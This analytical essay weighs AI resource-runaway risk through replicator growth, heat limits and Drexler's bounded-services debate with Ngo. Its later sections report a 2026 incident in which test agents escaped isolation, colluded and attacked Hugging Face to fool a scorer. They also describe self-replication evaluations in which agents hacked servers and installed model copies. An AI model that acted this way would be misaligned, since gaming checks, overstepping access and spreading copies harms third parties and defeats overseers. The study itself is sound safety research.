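Some people who worry about AI conclude that self-copying machines are a weak threat on their own. In the open, a machine has to find, identify and extract materials and cope with shortages while people try to destroy it. A mindless machine responds to each new obstacle in the same way, while its opponents learn. On this view, only intelligence could turn a local disaster into the end of humanity, so research on making AI safe would also cover most of the danger from replicators.

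People's motives also give the view some support. Nobody gains much from releasing grey goo, so only a malicious or very foolish person would build it, but an AI could go wrong even if the people responsible for it meant well and expected to profit.

But germs have killed enormous numbers of people without being able to think. A designer can also do the clever work in advance. A computer virus has no intelligence, but its author may have spent months finding the weakness it exploits. Someone could likewise design a replicator that hides in dark corners, sends a few copies elsewhere before anybody notices, and lives on something as common as carbon dioxide and water.

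Over several years, people could probably outwit a machine that never changes. If the machine copied itself every 100 seconds, they would have to rely on defences already in place, and their ability to learn would hardly matter. Mirror bacteria are another counterexample to the claim that replicators need AI, since they would have no intelligence either. The claim is therefore stronger for slow machines than for fast ones, and stronger for extinction than for mass death.

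### How fast factories could build factories

The premise of exponential growth is the easiest to examine with figures. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, sets out the main scenario in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories and robots together reproduce themselves about once a year using current physical technology. Finally, nanotechnology cuts that time to days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base the last figure on how costs fall as production grows and on comparisons with living things, which is much weaker evidence than they have for the one-year figure. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill call the middle stage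 "autonomous replicators", applying the language of the grey goo debate to machines the size of industrial estates.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, checked the one-year figure against government tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. John von Neumann, who had shown how a machine could copy itself, had also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder applied that method to the tables, replacing the workers with robots and computers.

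He assumed that AI could do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and that a $30,000 robot could replace a worker paid $30 an hour. Working round the clock, the robot would pay for itself in six weeks. With no other new technology, the economy then doubles in about a year. In the main case of an earlier instalment, *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 a year, doubling every ten or eleven months. Raising the cost of robots and computing tenfold slows growth only slightly.

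Binder then asked how much faster growth could be with better technology. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot multiply e-fold any faster than that. The payback time plays the same part as Freitas's replication time, T. Factories also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are too new to have repaid it. Binder's limit on the growth rate λ includes both costs:

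1 = λ·T₀ + λ²·A

T₀ is the payback time excluding the factories, and A measures the energy used to build them. For a grid with 1,000-kilometre power lines and batteries for the night, he estimated T₀ at 10.4 days and A at 154 days squared. These values give a growth rate λ of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across his designs, the limit on doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

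These panels, thin plastic films that only have to last a year, do not exist, and the solar material is not yet in large-scale production. The batteries depend on a catalyst that has worked for only hundreds of hours, and Binder used an AI model to estimate the size of the factories. The figure also reflects only the limit that energy puts on growth. He thought robots and computer chips, with their long supply chains, could be slower to expand. Nanotechnology would face the same constraints on storing and moving power, though he could not rule out a doubling time of several days if it did all its work on the spot.

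| Estimate | Main assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots replace all workers, current physical technology | About a year |
| Binder | 2017 production methods, everything reinvested | About a year; under two with construction delays |
| Binder | Half of output goes to people | 20 months |
| Binder | No fossil fuels, current production costs | Nearer two years than one |
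| Binder | Lightweight solar power, counting energy costs only | Ten days to a month |

Actual robot production is far from this. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms, a mature product with sales of about 570,000 a year, was doubling every eight years.

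Denain and Rivière also looked for parts that would run short, and found that precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint, are closest to a limit. Current world production would support about 500,000 humanoids a year if every reducer went to them. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. They thought production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if a huge demand for robots appeared at the end of 2027. Their figures leave out robots that build robots, which matter most to the resource-runaway argument, so they describe only the start of the process.

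Binder also expects the change to take years. Today's economy makes few robots and few of the tools needed to build more, so he estimated that total production would take several years to double the first time, and that electricity supply would take about four years. Annual doublings would come later.

The main objection to Binder's analyses is that they show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is, which is the harder question and the one people care about. Someone raised this on an online forum when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. His tables describe what each industry buys but don't show whether a few hundred industries could all expand at once without one falling behind. In a comment on Binder's first instalment, one reader argued that advanced chips could fall behind because their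 production is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his tables.

A commenter on the post about Drexler raises a more practical objection. The post cites an estimate that a robotic factory could copy itself in about five weeks. The commenter guessed that a machine shop would need around five years to copy everything it can make for itself, with much of that time spent on repetitive jobs such as making screws. Neither figure comes from a test. Present-day industry avoids the problem by buying screws from specialists, so a large automated economy should grow faster than an isolated factory, but it would also be harder to hide.

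Another commenter asked who would buy all the output, since production now exists to supply people. This objection applies to an economy that people run for their own benefit, but not to an AI that builds factories for its own purposes, because such an AI would need no customers.

### The heat limit applied to data centres

Growth at these speeds would eventually reach Freitas's heat limit. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that waste heat will become AI's main constraint in the coming decades. They point out that solar and wind power redirect energy that was already reaching the Earth, while fossil and nuclear power add extra heat. They expect AI to save energy at first by making industry more efficient, then to use up those savings as AI-run production expands far beyond today's level. The turning points in their curves are illustrations, not estimates.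 They also oppose slowing AI down because they consider growth a physical imperative of living systems, but this claim does not follow from the thermodynamics they cite.

The following worked example is not theirs or Freitas's, though it uses his formula. The International Energy Agency put data centres' electricity use at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Spread over the 8,760 hours of the year, that is 55 gigawatts, or 5.5 × 10¹⁰ watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. In Freitas's heat balance, a warming of four degrees takes about 10¹⁶ watts. The number of doublings between the two is

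log₂(10¹⁶ / 5.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 17.5

This table shows when data centres would pass that point and some earlier ones if their power use doubled every month, every year or every three years. The iodine, caesium and land figures are for Binder's lightweight solar panels.

| Stage | Power | Doublings | Monthly | Yearly | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the electricity the world now generates | 3.5 × 10¹² W | 6 | 6 months | 6 years | 18 years |
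| Known reserves of iodine and caesium run out | 10¹⁴ W | 11 | 11 months | 11 years | 32 years |
| Panels cover all the land on Earth | 6 × 10¹⁵ W | 17 | 17 months | 17 years | 50 years |
| Four degrees of warming | 10¹⁶ W | 17.5 | 17.5 months | 17.5 years | 52 years |

Growth would almost certainly stop or slow before the last row, and electricity is the first obstacle. Binder estimates that solar power built with present methods cannot double faster than about once every 13 months, even if every other input were unlimited. Data centres that doubled monthly would therefore have to take power from other users, and by the sixth month they would need all of it. People would lose light, heating and refrigeration when the planet had barely warmed.

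Solar power alone could not reach the last row, because there is not enough land. Solar panels can also warm the planet. Pale desert sand reflects about a third of sunlight and a dark panel about a tenth, so a panel there could add roughly as much heat as the electricity it delivers. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would do damage long before their direct heat mattered. That leaves nuclear power as the main way to reach the limit from the Earth's surface, and fission plants are slow to build.

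Several corrections bring the limit closer. Climatologists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, to warm the planet by around three degrees. On that basis, four degrees of warming would take only about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, a quarter of Freitas's figure, and data centres would reach it two doublings sooner. If all of industry doubled, as in Binder's scenario, growth would start from the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts humanity already uses, only nine doublings from Freitas's figure. The oceans would delay the warming by years, so with monthly doublings the machines would pass the limit well before thermometers showed it.

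Once growth reached the limit of four degrees of warming, about five more doublings would boil water. At one doubling a year, that would take only about five years.

Economists who study waste heat are less alarmed, because they assume that growth is much slower and that people respond to the damage. At 2.3% a year, energy use doubles every 30 years, so the 17.5 doublings would take more than five centuries. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, found that growth could continue for about a thousand years, partly because people can switch away from scarce resources. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* (2025) presents a model in which growth lasts only if someone addresses the heat. An AI whose goal gave no weight to the climate would respond only when the heat interfered with its machines.

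The limit also does not cap how much an AI can compute. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better chips could yield about a million times more computing from the same power, and better software perhaps ten trillion times more from the same chips. The gain from chips alone is equivalent to doubling the electricity supply 20 times. An AI whose goal required only calculation might therefore make a lot of progress without new power stations, but one whose goal required paperclips could not, because each paperclip still takes steel.

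Moving the machines into space would remove their heat from the Earth, but they would be hard to cool there. Zhu and Zhu note that heat can escape through a vacuum only by radiation, so orbiting data centres would need radiators several square kilometres in size. At room temperature, a flat panel radiating from both sides emits a little under one kilowatt per square metre. Radiating 10¹⁶ watts that way would take about 11 million square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of Europe.

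## Drexler's case for bounded AI and the agents built since

The resource-runaway argument depends on an AI having a goal that it could always achieve a little better with more resources. Drexler answered it much as he had answered grey goo in 2004. He accepted that people could build such an AI, but argued that they could get what they wanted from AI without building one.

### Services instead of one agent

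Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, that writers on AI risk had modelled superintelligence on an idealised human decision maker. They imagined one mind with its own goals, choosing whatever actions served them best.

The AI that companies were building looked quite different to Drexler. Developers trained a system for a task, such as translating text, and offered it as a service. He expected these services to expand until they covered nearly everything people can do, including developing new services. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services.

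In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019), an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, described each service as performing "a bounded task with bounded resources". The task has an end point, and the service gets a fixed allowance of time, money, computing power and access. The standard example is a translation system, which may need to know a lot about the world and could become better than any human translator. But its job ends when the document is translated, and owning a power station would not help it translate.

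Drexler also claimed that optimising a system harder can make it safer, if its task is bounded and its resources have a cost. A small calculation, which is not his, shows how this could work. Suppose a finished job is worth V dollars, and spending R dollars on it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−R/r), where r measures how hard the job is. The expected profit is

V·(1 − e^(−R/r)) − R

and it is highest when

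R = r·ln(V/r)

If the job is worth a million dollars and r is $1,000, the best budget is about $6,900. Making the job worth a thousand times as much would only double the best budget, to about $13,800. If the system does not have to count R as a cost, there is no best budget, because more spending always slightly improves the odds. Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its million paperclips has this problem.

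The result depends on V being fixed, and a business that earns more from every extra sale has no such limit. The result also depends on the system paying for everything it uses, since it has no reason to economise on anything it can take for free.

Drexler used one of Bostrom's own ideas to challenge the argument that an advanced AI would seek resources without limit. Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which is why a highly intelligent machine might pursue nothing but paperclips. Drexler pointed out that such a machine could equally have a goal with a deadline of Friday and a budget of ten dollars. Gathering resources and resisting shutdown would do little to achieve that goal. He added that a system made up of many services need not behave like a single agent, because the services can compete and criticise each other's work.

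Drexler did not consider AI services entirely safe. His report has a chapter on their risks, which include empowering malicious people and making it easier to build the dangerous kind of agent.

### The nanofactory, feature by feature

Ngo saw clear parallels with Drexler's work on nanotechnology. Peter McCluskey, who had criticised Freitas's heat limit in 2000, drew the same comparison in 2019, but thought the incentives were less clear for AI than for grey goo.

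| | Nanofactory, compared with a free-range replicator | AI service, compared with an open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Stays fixed in a case instead of moving through the environment | Runs when somebody calls it, with the access they grant, instead of running on and finding its own access |
| Direction | Follows an outside computer instead of its own blueprint | Follows a person's choice of task instead of choosing its own aims |
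| Supplies | Uses purified feedstock instead of foraging | Works within a budget instead of acquiring more |
| Growth | Can make another factory if somebody orders one | Can help to develop better AI if somebody runs the project |

For both nanotechnology and AI, Drexler proposed keeping exponential growth without a machine that grows by itself. AI services could speed up AI research, and so produce better services, without any single system rewriting itself.

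The comparison between AI services and nanofactory arms is weakest on what limits each to its task. An arm taken out of a nanofactory does nothing because it wasn't built to work alone. Most of today's AI services run on large language models, trained on enormous amounts of text. The model that translates a letter can also write software, plan a project and operate a computer, and only its instructions and permissions limit it to translation. Drexler had expected more specialised systems. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them.

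A nanofactory's supplies are also limited physically, because it cannot run on leaves, whereas an AI's budget is a rule that software or a person has to enforce.

### Whether AI systems have drives

Drexler (2025) returned to the subject in a newsletter post, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. He argued that people expect AI to compete for resources because every intelligence they have known evolved. Animals that failed to feed and protect themselves left no descendants, so survival came before everything else.

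AI developers select for performance on tasks, not for a model's own survival. They adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does better at its tasks, and they keep the designs and training methods that work. Drexler compared this to breeding domestic animals. Dairy cattle produce far more milk than their wild ancestors, but they need people to look after them. He concluded that AI systems by default have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or a role.

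The analogy with farm animals is only partly reassuring. Escaped domestic pigs do very well in the wild, so breeding for human use does not reliably remove an animal's ability to live without people.

Drexler admitted that the essay's title leaves out important qualifications, since AI systems can come to behave as if they had drives in several ways. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to survive and gain power, so they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions earn, can also produce goal-directed behaviour, as can designs that maintain a goal over time. He warned especially about economic pressure on AI and corporations. He considered all these risks contingent on choices that developers could make differently.

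He was more worried that AI systems would become very good at giving people what they appear to want, as social media already does, and that this would weaken people's judgement and control over their own lives.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his 2026 overview of the newsletter series, Drexler accepted that systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour gathering resources and preserving themselves. He and Omohundro therefore agree about what such a system would do but disagree about how likely people are to build one, which Drexler thinks depends on design and on the tasks people set.

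Drexler is right that intelligence alone does not make a system seek resources, but the way developers train their models does not ensure that those models will stay bounded. Customers pay for agents that finish long and difficult jobs, so developers have a reason to reward persistence. A persistent system will look for ways round obstacles, and some of those obstacles will be limits that people set on purpose.

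### The case for a single agent

Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built one system that surpassed humans at nearly everything. But he doubted that the services could be both safe and competitive. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can keep up with a unified agent.

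Marketing illustrates the dilemma. A service that drafts press releases is easy to check, but a company would need hundreds of such services and a way to coordinate them. A single service that runs the whole department would be far more convenient, but it would need to spend money, contact people and pursue a target for months.

Many tasks do not divide neatly. Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote his critique. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Engineers could let a system learn its own way to divide the work, which in machine learning often works better than a division that people design, but then people may not understand what each part is for. Ngo noted that if such parts counted as services, so would each lobe of the human brain.

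He also argued that many tasks draw on the same abilities, so building one system with all of them would probably be more efficient than building many that overlap. The success of language models supports this argument. Developers often adapt a general model to particular jobs, as Drexler's picture suggests, but they start from one system that can do many things.

Companies would also replace people for efficiency. Ngo imagined a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another's execution of it, so the company has no reason to keep a human in the post. The separate systems then merge into one that both decides and acts, and somebody gives it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats people discuss.

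Even if every service stayed within its limits, something would have to choose among them and combine their work on unfamiliar tasks. Ngo thought this overseer would need excellent planning skills, wide knowledge and enough time to carry out complicated plans. If it had its own goals, it could pursue them using the harmless services.

Finally, Ngo expected that people would eventually be able to build unified agents with unbounded goals, and that these would overtake the services. Drexler hoped that AI services would make it easier for governments to detect and prevent this, if they had the political will. Ngo thought it unwise to rely on worldwide coordination, which people are generally bad at. The Foresight drafters had raised much the same objection to Joy's proposed ban.

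### Drexler's replies

Drexler responds to the overseer problem by dividing up the overseer's job as well. He calls this arrangement an "open agency", in contrast to a single opaque agent. Several AI models draw up competing plans, and others look for flaws in them. People choose a plan or send it back. Other systems each carry out part of the plan with fixed authority and a fixed budget, while monitoring systems report problems. The plan includes steps for revising it, so no system has a reason to defend it against changes.

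He argued in the 2026 overview that people already organise large projects this way. Nobody who worked on the Moon landings understood everything about them, and no single agent controlled the whole. In the 2025 essay he claimed only that this structure reduces the risk, and said it does not address some kinds of failure.

Drexler answered the worry that the parts might conspire by arguing that a sensible design gives them opposing jobs. Critics and monitors succeed by finding fault, and none of the parts is built to promote the survival or power of a larger AI "self". People could then trust the system because of its structure, without a guarantee that every part was reliable.

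These replies show that a powerful system need not have a single agent in charge, but they give little evidence of how well it would perform without one. Ngo had expected this answer, and thought the real disagreement would then be about whether an overseer made of bounded services could compete with one without that restriction.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by a long-standing admirer, lists questions that Drexler says little about, including the circumstances in which people would want agents anyway. A participant in the 2019 discussion was more critical, complaining in a comment on the same essay on another site (*How and why to read Drexler on AI*) that Drexler ignored such questions when people asked him.

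### Whether the safe design is also the cheaper one

In 2004 Drexler told readers of Times Higher Education that manufacturing without self-replicating machines was "simpler and more efficient". The abilities that made a replicator dangerous also burdened whoever built it. His case for bounded AI would be just as strong if autonomy burdened AI developers in the same way.

The comparison with the nanofactory mostly holds for supplies. Computing power costs money, so nobody wants an agent that uses more than the job needs. Drexler wrote in the 2026 overview that for a bounded task, "optimization means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". One commenter called this "flatly false" and gave the example of a salesman who wants to sell as many goods as possible. Drexler is right about the cost of a single job, but the commenter is right that the number of jobs may have no limit. A company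 that earns a profit on each sale has good reason to prevent waste, but it will keep buying computers, buildings and electricity for as long as the profit lasts.

The incentive is the opposite for autonomy. A computer can instruct a nanofactory for almost nothing, but an AI service takes its instructions from a person, whose time may be the most expensive part of the job. Each decision an agent makes for itself saves some of that time, and in fields such as financial trading, a human check can take longer than the opportunity lasts. Customers are therefore often paying for the autonomy that Drexler wanted to leave out of AI.

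The agents on sale by 2026 show this pressure. In the newsletter *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) described giving Anthropic's Claude a job that he had wanted its help with for years. In under an hour, it copied the contents of his website, installed the software it needed and built him a search tool, while he wrote an essay and occasionally checked on it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral customer, but the work he describes is ordinary. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, success on software tasks of about an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. Agents have since taken on much longer jobs. For *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had a coding agent write all the code and run every experiment, while he only prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results.

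People also remove themselves from the process in small ways. Some coding agents have a built-in human approval step for commands and a setting that skips it. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, used that setting so their agents could work without interruption. An office worker with many approvals to click through might do the same.

Access follows the same pattern, since an agent is more useful if it can read somebody's email, edit their files and make payments. These examples don't show that anyone is selling an AI with an open-ended goal. Clark's agent finished its job, and customers mostly want jobs finished. There is therefore commercial support for Drexler's bounded tasks and budgets, but much less for the human direction that was supposed to keep the tasks bounded.

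### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

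The incident is evidence against the idea that a bounded task keeps an agent's behaviour within bounds. Each agent had one problem to solve, and many of the problems were impossible by mistake. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned work but joined it anyway. They expected the scorer to check whether their answer was right and whether they had obtained it in the intended way. As far as they knew, attacking another company carried no penalty in itself.

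It is much weaker evidence of an appetite for resources, because the agents were mainly looking for information about the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials among their other reasons for joining, but these could also help with the test. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which fits Drexler's claim that AI systems do not have an animal's drive to survive. Activity on the agents' main message board dropped sharply after many of their runs ended. However, the investigators studied only about a week of activity, and Greenblatt notes that a breach of OpenAI's own systems continued after that week. They also relied on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than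 a thousand long transcripts.

The critics and monitors Drexler recommends might have prevented the collusion, but the test had nothing like them. The agents had similar problems and a common interest in cheating, so they had good reason to cooperate. The case shows what can happen when a company runs huge numbers of similar agents without the structure he recommends. OpenAI called the internal model behind most of the activity "highly-persistent", a quality that also makes an agent better at long jobs.

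### Tests of whether a model can copy itself

An AI that could spread from computer to computer would be harder to stop, though copying is not part of the resource-runaway argument. Researchers separate the ability to do this from the tendency to try. Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research cite an earlier study in which more than half of the language models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had the necessary access. In another study, models sometimes tried to copy themselves elsewhere after being told they would be replaced.

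RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025 for the AI Security Institute, measured the skills an AI model would need to replicate itself: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (its parameters), installing them on new computers, and staying there. The best-performing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Because RepliBench tested each skill separately, it did not show whether a model could combine them.

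Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence. They instructed an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server on a closed test network and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Model it copied | Success when it tried | Success over all runs, including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
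| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their makers keep the weights on their own servers, so the models instead installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Their scores therefore measure how well they can install another model. Only the Qwen models replicated in the strict sense, and some often refused to try. The larger one refused in 77 of 124 runs.

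In one demonstration, a single prompt started a chain of copies across four computers on three continents. Each copy broke into the next machine and launched another copy without human help. The three steps took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, which is some 30 times slower than Freitas's replicators. The demonstration was a best case, since in controlled trials the second step succeeded 9% of the time and the third 6%. At those rates, a copy would need roughly 11 to 17 attempts to produce one successor.

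The targets were easy because each had one known kind of weakness and no defenders. They also had the expensive graphics chips that a large model needs. On the open internet, the number of poorly defended machines with such chips would set the carrying capacity, K, in the logistic equation.

The skills in these tests match the five capabilities that a grey goo machine would need, though not equally well.

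| Capability | Equivalent for an AI model | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Getting into another computer | Common on easy targets; the larger Qwen model gained full control in 64% of the runs it did not refuse |
| Shell | Surviving while the owner tries to remove it | RepliBench tested staying in place as a separate skill; the Palisade servers had no defenders |
| Control | Carrying its own weights, software and instructions | Complete for models with downloadable weights; missing for Claude and GPT |
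| Metabolism | Obtaining computing power and money | RepliBench tested this separately; Palisade supplied suitable machines |
| Fabrication | Starting a working copy | Up to 33% for models copying themselves, and 81% for Opus 4.6 copying Qwen |

The comparison is weakest on fabrication. A replicator builds its own body, but these models only install themselves on hardware that people have made, which makes them closer to viruses than to bacteria. Their dependence on advanced chips resembles the Foresight Institute's vitamin architecture, in which a machine cannot multiply without an ingredient that nature does not supply. However, data centres all over the world already have these chips.

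Unlike biological replicators, copied models normally do not evolve. Hintze points out that copying a weight file is exact, so natural selection has no mutations to work on. He tested another method, in which a very small language model produces a program that trains its offspring from scratch, and copying errors become mutations. In the simplest version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was lethal because almost any change broke the program. The Foresight drafters had wanted encryption to make mutations lethal to nanomachines in the same way. Longer programs with harmless padding did produce mutants that could reproduce, and in later experiments selection improved the replicators.

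When asked to write a replicator of this kind, five of nine leading models produced one that worked. None of the 18 smaller models that Hintze ran on local computers did. But the offspring contained little knowledge except how to reproduce. When Hintze had one of the smallest ordinary language models available teach a successor, the process took billions of tokens (short pieces of text) and days of computing, and transferred only part of the model's knowledge. He considers this method too expensive for large models at present and expects their size to make any secret spread easy to detect, though he adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

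Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile relaxed their rules on self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stricter safeguards. A 2024 revision reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects whether the company can release a model. Over roughly the same period, Claude's success rate in the Palisade test rose from 6% to 81%.

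Replication may still be the wrong ability to watch most closely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to copy themselves, because OpenAI had already launched tens of thousands of agents for its test.
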